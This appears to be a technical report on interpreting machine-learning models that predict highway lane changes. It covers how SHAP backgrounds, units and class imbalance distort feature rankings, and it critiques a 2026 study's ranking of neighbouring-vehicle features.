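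Sarpong and Commey warn that readers cannot compare scores for single inputs with scores for groups unless the study states its grouping. With Shapley values, a group's score also depends on whether its features are grouped before or after the calculation. For example, a logit might be the product of three features, two of which describe the same vehicle, with each feature equal to 1 and its baseline equal to 0. Each feature gets one third when scored separately, so the vehicle's total is two thirds, but the vehicle gets one half if its two features are scored as a single player.

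The analyst also has to decide whether to score flags for missing neighbours separately or together with the features they describe. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), a study of particles that carry drugs, adds the SHAP contribution of each missing-value flag to that of the feature it describes. A driving study could do the same with its occupancy flags, but an analyst who suspects that the model relies on empty positions should score the flags separately.

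### Units

Plain gradients depend on the units of the inputs. Suppose a logit falls by 0.02 for each metre of gap and rises by 1 for each metre per second of leftward speed. Speed ranks first because its gradient is 50 times as large as the gap's. If the engineer enters the gap in kilometres, its gradient becomes −20 and the gap ranks first, although the model makes the same predictions.

Multiplying each gradient by the feature's standard deviation removes the problem. The gap, with a standard deviation of 25 metres, then scores 0.5, and the speed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second, scores 0.3. Shapley values include this scaling automatically. According to *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021), a feature's total absolute Shapley value for the log-odds of a linear model is proportional to its weight times its standard deviation.

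An older approach ranks the inputs by the network's weights. *Predicting the Time Until a Vehicle Changes the Lane* (2021) adds up the weights that connect each feature to the first layer of an LSTM trained on highD. The distance to the left lane marking and the sideways acceleration ranked highest. These sums have the same weakness as gradients unless all inputs are on the same scale, and they produce only one ranking for the whole model.

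### Background data

Class imbalance can change an explanation even if the model stays exactly the same, because it affects the background data. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its background mean:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

Suppose the mean gap to the preceding vehicle is 60 metres for "keep lane", 30 metres for "change left" and 50 metres for "change right". The "change left" logit has a weight of −0.02 per metre, and the gap in the window being explained is 35 metres. If the background is 99% lane keeping and 0.5% each kind of lane change, its mean gap is 59.8 metres, and the score is −0.02 × (35 − 59.8), or about 0.50. If the background has equal shares of the three classes, its mean gap is 46.7 metres and the score is about 0.23.

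| Background | Mean gap (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% keep, 0.5% each change | 59.8 | 0.50 |
| 29:1:1, as in Shi and colleagues' training data for highD | 58.7 | 0.47 |
| Half keep, as in De Cristofaro and colleagues' balanced data | 50.5 | 0.31 |
| Equal classes | 46.7 | 0.23 |
| Left changes only | 30.0 | −0.10 |

Another feature with the same mean in every class and a score of 0.40 would rank below the gap with the first two backgrounds and above it with the next two. With the last background, the gap's score changes sign because 35 metres is a long gap for a left change. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives a similar example for the model x₁ − x₂² at x₂ = 4. The Shapley value of x₂ is −3 if x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5, but +12 if the range is 2 to 8. The gradient is −8 in both cases.

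These scores are all valid, but each compares the window with a different background. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes the background as defining what it means for a feature to be absent. *The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that analysts should choose it deliberately, based on the contrast they want to examine. The equal-class background compares the window with the average on a hypothetical road where two thirds of the windows show lane changes. Lane-keeping windows are probably a better background for finding out why a model predicts a lane change instead of lane keeping. A random sample at highD's natural class proportions gives almost the same background.

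*RelShap* (2026) assumes that the choice of reference data has a negligible effect as long as those data follow the training distribution. But lane-change researchers often rebalance their training data and then test on natural traffic, so the training and test sets, the two obvious sources of reference data, have different distributions.

Taking the difference between two classes' average scores for a feature avoids the problem, at least for linear models. Changing the background shifts the feature's score by the same amount in every window, so the difference stays the same. In the example, the average left-change window scores 0.6 more than the average lane-keeping window with any of these backgrounds.

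### Do balanced backgrounds give better rankings?

In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) tested the equal-class option on records of 44,918 intensive-care patients, 8.8% of whom died. They trained one neural network on 21 variables to predict death and explained it with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP values for neural networks. They then raised the share of deaths to 50%, either in the background data alone or also among the patients whose predictions they explained.

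They judged each ranking by training new networks on only its top few variables. They then measured each network's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor.

| Variables used | Original data | Balanced background | Both balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.733 | 0.747 | 0.747 |
| 4 | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| 5 | 0.772 | 0.778 | 0.775 |
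| 9 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| 12 | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0.821 |
| 20 | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.830 |

The gain is small and disappears as the number of variables grows. With twelve or more variables, the results differ by at most 0.001, as expected, since the lists then contain mostly the same variables. Partial balancing sometimes made the results worse. With 20% deaths in both sets, the five-variable model reached only 0.763.

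The 95% confidence interval for the full model's AUC is 0.814 to 0.841, about twice as wide as the gain of 0.014 for three variables. The comparison is probably somewhat more precise than this suggests, because all the models were tested on the same patients. But Liu and colleagues explained only one trained network, so the gain could be specific to it.

Heart rate, diastolic blood pressure and mean blood pressure rose in the ranking when the background data was balanced, then fell when the explained patients were balanced too. Balancing also removed most of the 14 "abnormal points" Liu and colleagues had marked, where a patient's score went against the general trend for that variable.

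The bigger limitation for finding learned biases is that the test shows which variables are useful to a newly trained model, while the analyst wants to know which ones the existing model relies on. A biased feature can be highly predictive on data from the same roads. The study is therefore a good reason to report results for more than one background, but weak evidence that the balanced background is correct.

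### Later studies of rare classes

Most of the later work varies the training data, so the model changes along with its explanation. *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets* (Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan, 2024) found that SHAP and LIME explanations became less stable as the class imbalance grew. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs near one example.

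Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, extended this to four datasets and four types of model. They drew 25 training sets of equal size at each of eight default rates from 1% to 30%, retrained the models and compared the importances for the same 300 applicants. The importances varied most at default rates of 1% and 3%, but in two of the datasets the SHAP rankings did not become steadily less stable as imbalance increased. The small number of defaulters may explain much of the effect, since the smallest dataset would leave only about seven to learn from at the 1% rate.

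Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, report a more dramatic result for lung cancer, which affected 0.6% of the patients in their British records. They compared models trained on the original class proportions with models trained on equal classes, and the top ten features agreed in rank less than 10% of the time for both SHAP and LIME. This measure counts only features in exactly the same position, so if the first feature moved to tenth place and the others each moved up one, the agreement would be zero. Predictive performance also changed, so the result does not show how much of the disagreement comes from the explanation method.

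In *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (July 2025) asked whether explanations of rare cases stay stable when the input changes slightly. Their network predicts frost damage in Polish municipalities from eight weather variables, and only 1% of the examples are frost events. They kept all days from each municipality in the same data split. F1 on the test set rounded to 1.00 for the common class but was 0.51 for frost.

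For each frost event, they generated about 100 slightly altered versions by moving its values towards those of similar real examples. They kept only versions that the model still assigned to the same class, then compared the feature rankings.

| Method | Mean rank correlation with altered versions | Rank correlation with their weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 89.3% | 97.6% |
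| LRP | 76.8% | 89.9% |
| Combination of the three | 79.0% | 89.2% |

DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network. LRP did worst, partly because it sometimes returned only zeros. When Vascotto and colleagues added random noise to the inputs instead of moving them towards real examples, the rankings became less stable, especially for frost events. An analyst who tests a driving model with random changes to gaps and speeds could therefore underestimate how stable its rare-class explanations are in realistic traffic.

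A model with a learned bias could have perfectly stable explanations, so high stability is only partly reassuring. Vascotto and colleagues also didn't vary the baseline, and they leave varying the imbalance to future work. Of these studies, only the one by Liu and colleagues isolates the effect of the background on a fixed model.

### How certain is a rank?

A published ranking usually comes from one trained model and one run of the attribution method, and chance affects both. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They first retrained the model with different random seeds, then kept the model fixed and drew new background samples of 100 examples. Retraining generally mattered more on small datasets, and resampling the background mattered more on large ones.

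On one credit dataset, with the neural network fixed, the top feature for the same applicant differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96% to 97% of runs. The scores hardly changed, but a small change can reorder features with similar scores. Replacing the background with a few cluster centres made the runs agree more, but often on a different top three than the full training data gave.

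These results concern single predictions. Averaging over many windows should remove some of the noise, but not an error in a background sample that all the windows share. At a class ratio of 250:1:1, a random background of 100 windows has a 45% chance of containing no lane changes. Drawing a fixed number of windows from each class and weighting them to the intended proportions would avoid this.

An analyst should train the model with perhaps ten different seeds and report the range of ranks for each feature. If the gap to the right preceding vehicle ranks between first and third in every run, that is much stronger evidence than a first place in a single run. If the model is already in use, runs with other seeds show only whether training on the same data tends to make a model rely on that feature, so the analyst must also examine the model in use.

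The ranking also varies with the choice of windows. A bootstrap can estimate this additional uncertainty by drawing examples at random with replacement, recomputing the ranking, and repeating this many times. Each draw should take a whole vehicle with all its windows, because windows from the same manoeuvre overlap. With 25 overlapping windows per manoeuvre, drawing them individually could make the confidence interval up to five times too narrow, since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

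Vehicles in the same recording also share traffic conditions, so resampling whole recordings is safer still. But most of highD's recordings come from one site, and its six sites are too few for a reliable bootstrap. An analyst can leave out one site at a time, retrain the model and compare the rankings. If the gap to the right preceding vehicle drops from first place to tenth without the dominant site, its high rank probably came from the traffic there.

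## How can unbalanced data make a model lean on one neighbour?

Class imbalance can shift a model's weight onto a particular neighbouring vehicle because real models have few lane changes to learn from and never fit the data perfectly. In the ideal case, imbalance would change only a constant in the model and would not make it rely on one neighbour more than another.

### The log-odds identity

For a window with feature values x, Bayes' rule gives:

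log [p(left | x) / p(keep | x)] = log [p(x | left) / p(x | keep)] + log [p(left) / p(keep)]

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the two classes, which is L − K in a three-class model. The first term on the right, the log likelihood ratio, compares how common these gaps and speeds are before a left change with how common they are during lane keeping. The second term contains only the class priors, so it is the same for every window. It is −5.5 when there are 250 lane-keeping windows for each left-change window, and zero when the two classes are equally common.

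If a researcher discards lane-keeping windows at random until the classes are equal in size, the remaining lane-keeping windows keep the same mix of gaps and speeds. The likelihood ratio therefore stays the same, and the log-odds of every window rise by 5.5. Fithian and Hastie derive this result in *Local case-control sampling* (2013). Epidemiologists have long used it to study rare diseases with equal numbers of patients and healthy people. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the theorem for logistic regression, which models the log-odds as a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. Sampling by class changes the constant, but researchers can still estimate the weights correctly.

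In an invented example, the gap to the preceding vehicle is normally distributed, with a mean of 60 metres during lane keeping and 30 metres before a left change, and a standard deviation of 25 metres in both cases. The correct weight is then (30 − 60)/25², or −0.048 per metre, whatever the class ratio.

| Keep to left | Weight per metre | Constant | p(left) at 30 m | Rise in p(left) per metre closer |
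|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | −0.048 | 2.16 | 67% | 1.06 points |
| 29:1 | −0.048 | −1.21 | 6.6% | 0.30 points |
| 250:1 | −0.048 | −3.36 | 0.8% | 0.04 points |

The last column shows why probability scores still change. The slope of the probability is p(1 − p) times the weight, so the same gap appears about 27 times less influential at 250:1 than with equal classes. With three classes, the class prior can also change the order of features in a probability ranking, as it did for leftward speed in the three-feature model.

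Under the identity, the weights stay the same only if sampling depends on the class alone. Fithian and Hastie point out that if sampling also depends on the features, the shift in the log-odds varies with them. De Cristofaro and colleagues take at most one lane-keeping window per vehicle track. On a 420-metre stretch, a vehicle at 20 metres per second stays in view for 21 seconds and one at 35 metres per second for 12. Sampling frames at random would therefore include 1.75 times as many windows from the slower vehicle, whereas with one window per track the two vehicles count equally. The difference in the log-odds shift between these two speeds is log 1.75, or 0.56, so the choice of sampling rule alone would change the weight on the target vehicle's speed.

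### Models that are too simple

Fithian and Hastie also give an example in which sampling by class reverses the sign of a weight. In a fictitious population, half of the people eat oatmeal and a tenth have a family history of a rare disease. Oatmeal raises the risk for people with a family history and lowers it for everyone else. A logistic regression without a term for this interaction has only one weight for oatmeal, which is 1.4 in the full population but −0.83 in a sample with equal numbers of ill and healthy people.

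This happens because logistic regression fits most closely where the predicted probability is near one half. In the full population, only people with a family history have an appreciable risk, so they determine the weight. Balancing the sample raises all the probabilities, so the other 90% of people begin to affect the weight too.

Something similar could easily happen with neighbouring vehicles. A long gap to the left following vehicle matters mostly when the preceding vehicle is slow, because otherwise the driver has little reason to overtake. A linear model must give the gap one weight, and the class ratio affects whether this weight mainly reflects driving behind a slow vehicle or on an open road. LightGBM and neural networks can represent such interactions, so they should be less affected.

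### Few lane changes, penalties and early stopping

A recording with millions of lane-keeping windows may contain little information about lane changes. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves that the error in the weights shrinks with the square root of the number of rare events, not of the total number of examples. The proof assumes independent examples, so 25 overlapping windows from one manoeuvre provide little more information than one window. These errors aren't biased towards any particular neighbour, but with dozens of features, a few will probably receive too much weight by chance.

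Engineers limit such errors with regularisation, usually a penalty on large weights. Imbalance can make this penalty much stronger relative to the data. If the software averages the loss over all windows, the data's influence on a weight is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is one class's share of the windows. This is about 0.25 with equal classes but only 0.004 at 250:1, so the same penalty is about 63 times as strong relative to the data.

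A strong penalty also spreads weight from a feature that matters to others that are correlated with it. Suppose that only the gap to the left following vehicle affects the driver's decision, with a true weight of 1, and that the gap to the left preceding vehicle has a correlation of 0.8 with it. With a penalty on squared weights and a quadratic approximation of the loss, the fitted weights are:

w = (Σ + κI)⁻¹Σβ

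Here Σ is the correlation matrix, I is the identity matrix, β contains the true weights (1 and 0), and κ is the strength of the penalty relative to the data. At κ = 0.01, the weights are 0.97 for the left following vehicle and 0.02 for the left preceding one. At κ = 0.63, which is 63 times as strong, they are 0.49 and 0.25. The irrelevant neighbour now has half the weight of the relevant one. (If the software sums the loss over windows instead of averaging it, most of this difference disappears.)

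Testing on data similar to the training data may not reveal the problem. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between test loss and reliance on spurious correlations, which are statistical links with no causal basis. Relying on them can therefore improve predictions on data from the same source.

Stopping training early has a similar effect. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks first learn how frequent each label is and ignore the input. When the weights start from zero, each weight's first change is proportional to its feature's covariance with the label. In the example, the left preceding gap would at first gain 80% as much weight as the left following gap, and only further training would separate the two weights.

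Imbalance delays that separation. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022) trained a network on two classes with a ratio of 60:1. Recall for the common class quickly reached 100%, while recall for the rare class fell to zero before recovering. They show that a small training step reduces the loss of both classes only if 1 + C cos α > 0, where C is the length of the larger class gradient divided by that of the smaller, and α is the angle between them. At C = 60, this condition fails once the angle exceeds about 91 degrees. An engineer who watches only accuracy could stop training before the rare class recovers.

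### Flexible models and rare exceptions

A large network can fit every training example by memorising the exceptions to a misleading pattern. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to classify hair as blond or not blond in photographs of celebrities, where most of the blond people were women. The smallest network had a test error of 25.6% on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender. The largest networks made no errors in training, but their test error on their worst combination was over 60%, even though training gave the rare combinations extra weight.

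They then simulated 3,000 examples in which a misleading feature agreed with the class 90% of the time. Large models again did badly on the examples where it disagreed, but the harm disappeared when agreement fell to 50%. The two classes were equally large throughout, so the harm came from the imbalance between examples that followed the misleading pattern and examples that broke it, rather than from class imbalance.

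However, the two kinds of imbalance often occur together, because the exceptions within a rare class are even rarer. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that 24,267 of 162,770 celebrity photographs showed blond people, and only 1,387 of those showed men. On average over four datasets, ordinary training reached 73.5% accuracy on the worst group. Sampling the classes equally raised this to 76.2%, but discarding examples from the larger class lowered it to 69.6%. Balancing the groups worked better, reaching 78.4% with equal sampling and 78.8% with discarding.

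*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) explains how class balancing can backfire. Discarding examples from the common class also discards its exceptions. In a driving dataset, lane-keeping windows with a short gap to the right preceding vehicle show that such a gap often occurs without a lane change. Keeping only one lane-keeping window in 250 removes almost all of these examples. Repeating or upweighting the rare class avoids this loss, but in long training runs on two datasets, worst-group accuracy ended up no better than without balancing.

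More exceptions don't always help, though. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only the largest number. As the share of examples in which the shortcut worked rose from 50% to 90%, two-layer networks with two attention heads went from succeeding in 0% of runs to 77%, while the smallest one-layer networks fell from 33% to 0%. Chou and Hoang suggest that examples solved by the shortcut soon stop contributing to training, so the exceptions dominate. But at 50% the shortcut is no better than guessing, so the two-layer networks must have failed there for a reason other than relying on it, perhaps by memorising the examples. These results don't justify using unbalanced driving data.

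### Routes to a particular neighbour

These general weaknesses can combine with how researchers record traffic to make a model favour one neighbouring vehicle. The explanations below are inferences from the datasets, not experimental findings.

With very few lane changes, a feature of one neighbour can have the same value in all of them by coincidence, and the model may learn to rely on it. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to the class and true half the time. The probability that it has the same value in all n examples of the rare class is 2^(1−n). For ten lane changes this is 1 in 512, so among 900 independent features we would expect one or two to match by chance. Having many lane-keeping windows helps, because about half of them would have that same value too, which shows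 that the feature is uninformative.

The number of lane changes therefore probably matters more than the ratio. In Hackstein and Bender's experiments on three image tasks, doubling the rare examples from 100 to 200 raised the F1 of ordinary networks by four to eight points, while tripling the ratio from 10:1 to 30:1 lowered it by two to four points. HighD has thousands of lane changes, so a pure coincidence of this kind is unlikely across the whole dataset. But one slow lorry can cause a dozen similar overtakes in a few minutes, and a model trained on a small subset could easily learn the gaps around that lorry.

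Traffic rules also make left and right lane changes differ. German drivers must generally keep right and overtake on the left, so a left change often begins an overtake and a right change often ends one. After the overtake, the slower vehicle is the right following vehicle. A model trained on highD could therefore learn that a short gap to this vehicle means "change right". That inference is reasonable on a German motorway but less so on a Californian freeway, where drivers may overtake on either side. Imbalance adds to the problem if the data contain too few right changes made for other reasons to correct the pattern.

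Ramps force drivers to change lane at fixed places. A driver on an entry ramp has to move left before the lane ends. There is no lane further right, so all three right-hand positions are empty. A model with no feature for the distance to the end of the lane may treat those empty positions as a sign of "change left". On an ordinary stretch, the same positions are also empty for every vehicle in the right-hand lane, but most of those vehicles stay in that lane.

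The value used to mark a missing neighbour can strengthen this effect. Suppose a position is empty in 30% of windows, and the engineer enters a gap of 500 metres for those windows. If the real gaps have a mean of 50 metres and a standard deviation of 25, the whole column has a standard deviation of 207 metres. After standardisation, a 25-metre difference between two real gaps is only 0.12 units, while an average real gap and an empty position differ by 2.2 units. A model trained briefly or with a penalty on large weights can use the second difference with a much smaller weight, so it may respond mainly to whether a vehicle is there.

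A code of zero causes a different problem, because a linear model then treats an empty lane like a vehicle right beside the target. Either code can also reveal which lane the target is in, since positions beyond the edge of the road are always empty. A model could learn from this that no vehicle changes right from the right-hand lane, which is correct but has nothing to do with the neighbours.

The edge of the camera's view causes a bigger problem. Near the end of the recorded stretch, the preceding vehicle has often left the picture, so its gap gets the missing-neighbour code. The target vehicle's next lane change may also happen outside the picture. If the researcher labels windows with such unseen lane changes "keep lane", the model can learn that a missing preceding vehicle means lane keeping. At 30 metres per second and with a three-second horizon, this could affect the last 90 of highD's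 420 metres. Discarding windows whose future is not fully visible would remove the false labels.

### Legitimate reliance

A neighbour can also rank high in a good model. A driver who wants to move left checks the left following vehicle, so a model that didn't use it would probably be worse. Many patterns can be explained both by how people drive and by how the data were recorded.

| Pattern | Legitimate explanation | Possible learned bias |
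|---|---|---|
| Left following vehicle far away or absent before "change left" | The driver has room to move over | Vehicles behind have not yet entered the picture |
| Short gap to the preceding vehicle before "change left" | The driver wants to overtake | A few slow lorries caused most of the recorded overtakes |
| Short gap to the right preceding vehicle before "change right" | The driver is joining a queue for an exit | The model applies the pattern where there is no exit |
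| No vehicle on the right before "change left" | The lane is about to end | The model applies the pattern to any right-hand lane |

A closer left following vehicle should normally make "change left" less likely, so the opposite effect would be suspicious. It would not be conclusive, because drivers in dense traffic accept short gaps that they would refuse on an open road. An effect in the expected direction could equally come from the edge of the picture.

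### Experimental evidence

Very little of the experimental evidence on imbalance and feature reliance comes from driving. In *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024) studied networks that recognise 40 facial attributes, such as baldness. They compared two networks of the same design, one trained on the natural class proportions and one trained with extra weight for the rare class of each attribute. For 10,458 test photographs, they measured how much of an attribution map fell inside the part of the face where they expected the evidence to be.

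Only 2.3% of the people in the photographs were bald. When the unweighted network predicted "bald", 74.4% of the map lay in the expected region, but when it predicted "not bald", only 0.1% did. With class weights, the shares were 68.7% and 43.1%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the unweighted network recognised the common class mainly from its constant term, or from image corners that served as a second constant.

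This fits the log-odds identity, since a rare class gives the constant a large negative value and the model needs evidence only to predict that class. A driving model might likewise predict "keep lane" unless something indicates a change, and the features ranked for "keep lane" would then hardly matter. However, the size of the effect depends on the attribution method, as two other methods put 14% and 16% of the "not bald" map in the expected region. The comparison also covers only two networks and does not show that imbalance increases reliance on a wrong feature.

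Zuo, Mak and colleagues (2025), in *Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis*, offer more direct evidence, but from a toy problem. They trained a linear classifier on two features, one useful for recognising both classes and one useful mainly for the negative class. With equal classes, the weights had sizes of 0.858 and 0.514 respectively, scaled so that their squares sum to one. With 10% positives, they were 0.663 and 0.749, so the feature useful mainly for the negative class now had the larger weight.

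This result appears to contradict the identity, since only the class ratio changed, probably because the model was too simple. A low value of the second feature pointed to the positive class, while a high value was weak evidence either way, so the true log-odds are probably not linear. Zuo and colleagues also do not mention a constant term, so it is unclear whether the classifier had one. Without a constant, the weights would have to absorb the class prior. The unbalanced classifier recognised only 0.1% of positive training examples, so its weights are poor evidence of how a working model behaves. Zuo and colleagues' method for reducing such reliance improved macro-F1 on five medical datasets, but those experiments did not measure which features the models used.

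In driving, the clearest examples concern the target vehicle's own motion. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that steady, straight driving dominates the training data for imitation-learning models, and that their inputs contain many spurious correlations. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes one result, the "inertia problem", in which a stopped vehicle may never start again because low speed and no acceleration often occur together in the training data.

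*The Importance of Balanced Data Sets* (Mirus, Stewart and Conradt, 2020) comes closest to addressing the question of neighbouring vehicles. The researchers predicted vehicle positions over the next five seconds from recordings of test drives on motorways in southern Germany. About 14% of the samples contained a lane change. They trained LSTMs either on all samples or only on the lane-change samples, so neither training set was balanced.

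The LSTM that received only the target vehicle's positions performed about the same either way. Two others also received the positions of surrounding vehicles, in a special vector encoding. After training on lane changes alone, they predicted sideways movement during lane changes better than all the other models, but did worse on the full set of samples. The excess of straight driving could have kept them from using the neighbours. But another LSTM given the same surrounding vehicles in a simpler encoding did not match them, so the encoding must have mattered too. Mirus and colleagues measured only errors in position, so their results don't show which neighbours any of the models relied on.

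## What did the 2026 highway-ramp study find, and what does its ranking show?

In January 2026, Abouras and Elias compared lane-change prediction on ordinary motorway with prediction at entries and exits. They also ranked the 15 most influential inputs for each class, which they call "feature biases". They said they did this because their data was unbalanced. But they had balanced the classes before training and testing, so the ranking cannot show that imbalance caused any of the preferences in it.

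### The data

The study used highD for ordinary motorway sections and exiD for the sections that connect them to ramps. Before balancing, the one-second windows fell into the following classes.

| Recordings | Left | Keep | Right | Keep to left | Keep to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD | 150,645 | 36,080,998 | 178,715 | 240:1 | 202:1 |
| exiD | 316,972 | 13,857,584 | 200,593 | 44:1 | 69:1 |

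Left changes outnumber right changes in exiD, probably because vehicles joining a German motorway have to move left.

From one second to two, the highD total falls by 2.76 million windows, or 25 for each of the 110,500 vehicles. Abouras and Elias therefore seem to have discarded windows whose future lay outside the camera's view. If so, their highD labels avoid the false "keep lane" examples that the edge of the view can create.

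Some of the other counts must be wrong. For exiD, "keep" and "right" have the same count at two seconds (3,537,031) and again at three seconds (575,544). The highD counts at three seconds add up to only 12.3 million, but the totals for the other horizons imply about 30.9 million. These may be printing errors. They don't affect the one-second figures, but they make it harder to check what the models were trained on.

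### The model and its accuracy

The model receives five frames, which cover a fifth of a second. Each frame has six numbers for the target vehicle (position, velocity and acceleration, each in two directions) and three for each of its eight neighbours (distance, difference in velocity and difference in acceleration). That makes 30 numbers per frame and 150 in total.

Much of this design comes from *A Novel Model for Driver Lane Change Prediction* (Nejadhossein Qasemabadi, Mozaffari and colleagues, 2023). That paper's model used only the 120 neighbour inputs and distinguished lane changes from lane keeping on highD with 92.4% accuracy. Abouras and Elias added the target vehicle's own motion and the direction of the lane change.

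The study's network is a two-layer LSTM with 275,843 parameters. That count exactly matches a network with 128 units per layer that reads all 150 inputs in a single step. Reading the five frames one after another, 30 numbers at a time, would require only 214,403 parameters. So the network probably never used its memory, and treated the target's position at five moments as five separate inputs.

Abouras and Elias chose the horizons by asking experienced drivers to make 20 lane changes in each of two cars on empty roads. The lane changes took two to six seconds, and passengers mostly rated those under four seconds as very dangerous. The horizons run from one to four seconds. For each horizon, the researchers trained a three-class model and a two-stage alternative, in which one network detects a lane change and another predicts its direction. Accuracies are in per cent.

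| Horizon | highD, three classes | highD, change or keep | highD, direction | Ramps, three classes | Ramps, change or keep | Ramps, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 97.8 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 82.8 | 87.8 | 96.7 |
| 2 s | 98.4 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 87.5 | 94.5 |
| 3 s | 97.4 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 78.1 | 85.5 | 93.4 |
| 4 s | 94.6 | 94.4 | 99.5 | 76.9 | 83.3 | 82.2 |

Prediction is harder at ramps, by 15 percentage points at one second and almost 18 at four. Abouras and Elias prefer the three-class model because the two-stage version needs about twice the resources for similar accuracy. A prediction took about a second, surprisingly long for such a small network, and they accept that this makes the one-second model useless in practice.

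Balanced tests also make the models look more precise than they would be on naturally unbalanced data. On highD at one second, the change-or-keep network had a recall of 99.5% and a precision of 97.7%. With equal classes, this means it raised a false alarm in about 2.3% of lane-keeping windows. At the natural class proportions, the same error rate would produce about 830,000 false alarms and 328,000 correct detections, so only 28% of the predicted lane changes would be real.

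The direction results on highD are suspiciously good. Part of the explanation is that a vehicle in either outer lane can change lanes in only one direction. Wang and Gao give the share of lane changes between each pair of lanes at highD's main site. Based on those shares, a model that used only the current lane, and predicted the more common direction from the middle lane, would be right about 82% of the time. Sideways drift reveals the direction of many of the remaining lane changes, but probably not four seconds ahead.

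Another possible explanation is that the test set contained near-copies of training windows. Consecutive windows share four of their five frames, and Abouras and Elias don't say whether they kept all windows from one vehicle together when they split the data into 80% for training and 20% for testing.

### The fifteen features for each class

The table below gives each quantity's positions in the three lists. A quantity can appear up to five times in a list, once for each frame.

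| Quantity | Left | Keep | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own position, x | 1, 2, 6, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 11 | 1, 2, 3, 7 |
| Own position, y | 3, 4, 5, 7, 13 | 6, 9, 10, 12 | 4, 5, 6, 11, 15 |
| Distance to left following | 9, 14 | 4, 7, 8 | 13 |
| Distance to left preceding | 8, 11, 12 | – | 8, 14 |
| Distance to preceding | 15 | – | – |
| Distance to right preceding | – | 5, 13 | 9, 10 |
| Distance to following | – | 14, 15 | 12 |

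Abouras and Elias conclude that the target's own position and the distance to the left following vehicle influence all three classes. In their reading, the distances to the preceding and left preceding vehicles bias the model towards "left", those to the right preceding and following vehicles bias it towards "keep", and those to the left preceding, right preceding and following vehicles bias it towards "right".

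The target's position accounts for 26 of the 45 entries in the lists, although only 10 of the 150 inputs describe it. Lists chosen at random would contain about three such entries. The other 19 entries are distances to neighbours. Speeds and accelerations, including relative ones, make up 100 of the inputs but never appear in the lists.

This is odd because sideways speed is one of the most direct signs of a lane change. Nejadhossein Qasemabadi and colleagues show part of a highD track in which a vehicle is already moving sideways at 1.2 metres per second eleven frames before it crosses into the next lane.

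A partial explanation for relative speed is that Abouras and Elias use only the size of each difference, without its sign. A preceding vehicle 5 metres per second slower than the target therefore has the same value as one 5 metres per second faster, although only the slower one gives the driver a reason to overtake. The model could recover the sign from the change in distance, but that change is only 0.8 metres over the five frames. The target's own velocity should not have this problem, but it is missing too.

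The distances are also unsigned straight-line distances, so they combine the gap along the road with the sideways offset. The neighbour's name still shows whether it is ahead or behind.

The evidence is uneven across neighbours. The left following vehicle has six entries, three of them in the top eight for "keep". The claim about the preceding vehicle and "left" is based on a single frame in fifteenth place, and the claim about the following vehicle and "right" on a single frame in twelfth. The preceding vehicle is also the only neighbour that appears for just one class. The left preceding vehicle appears for both "left" and "right", so it might help the classifier distinguish changing lane from staying, or one direction from the other. Contrast scores could show which.

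The order of the frames probably means very little. For "left", the target's x position in the fourth frame ranks first, but its x position in the fifth frame isn't in the list. At 120 km/h, the two values differ by 1.3 metres.

### Has the model memorised locations?

The model may have learned where on the recorded roads drivers change lane. The x and y coordinates are positions in the drone's picture in highD and distances from a fixed point near each site in exiD, so neither set applies to other roads.

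The forced lane changes at ramps make this plausible. The *exiD (LevelX)* page in the documentation for Tactics2D, a driving-simulation toolkit, maps the lane changes at each exiD site and describes sharp increases near entries and exits. But its code counts every change of map segment as a lane change, and a vehicle can enter a new segment while driving straight, so part of the increase may be spurious.

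Tactics2D's *highD (LevelX)* finds no strong spatial pattern in highD's lane changes, but Wang and Gao looked more closely at the dominant site and found that lane changes become more frequent towards the suspected ramps. A model could exploit this pattern, although the same x and y values also occur at the other five sites.

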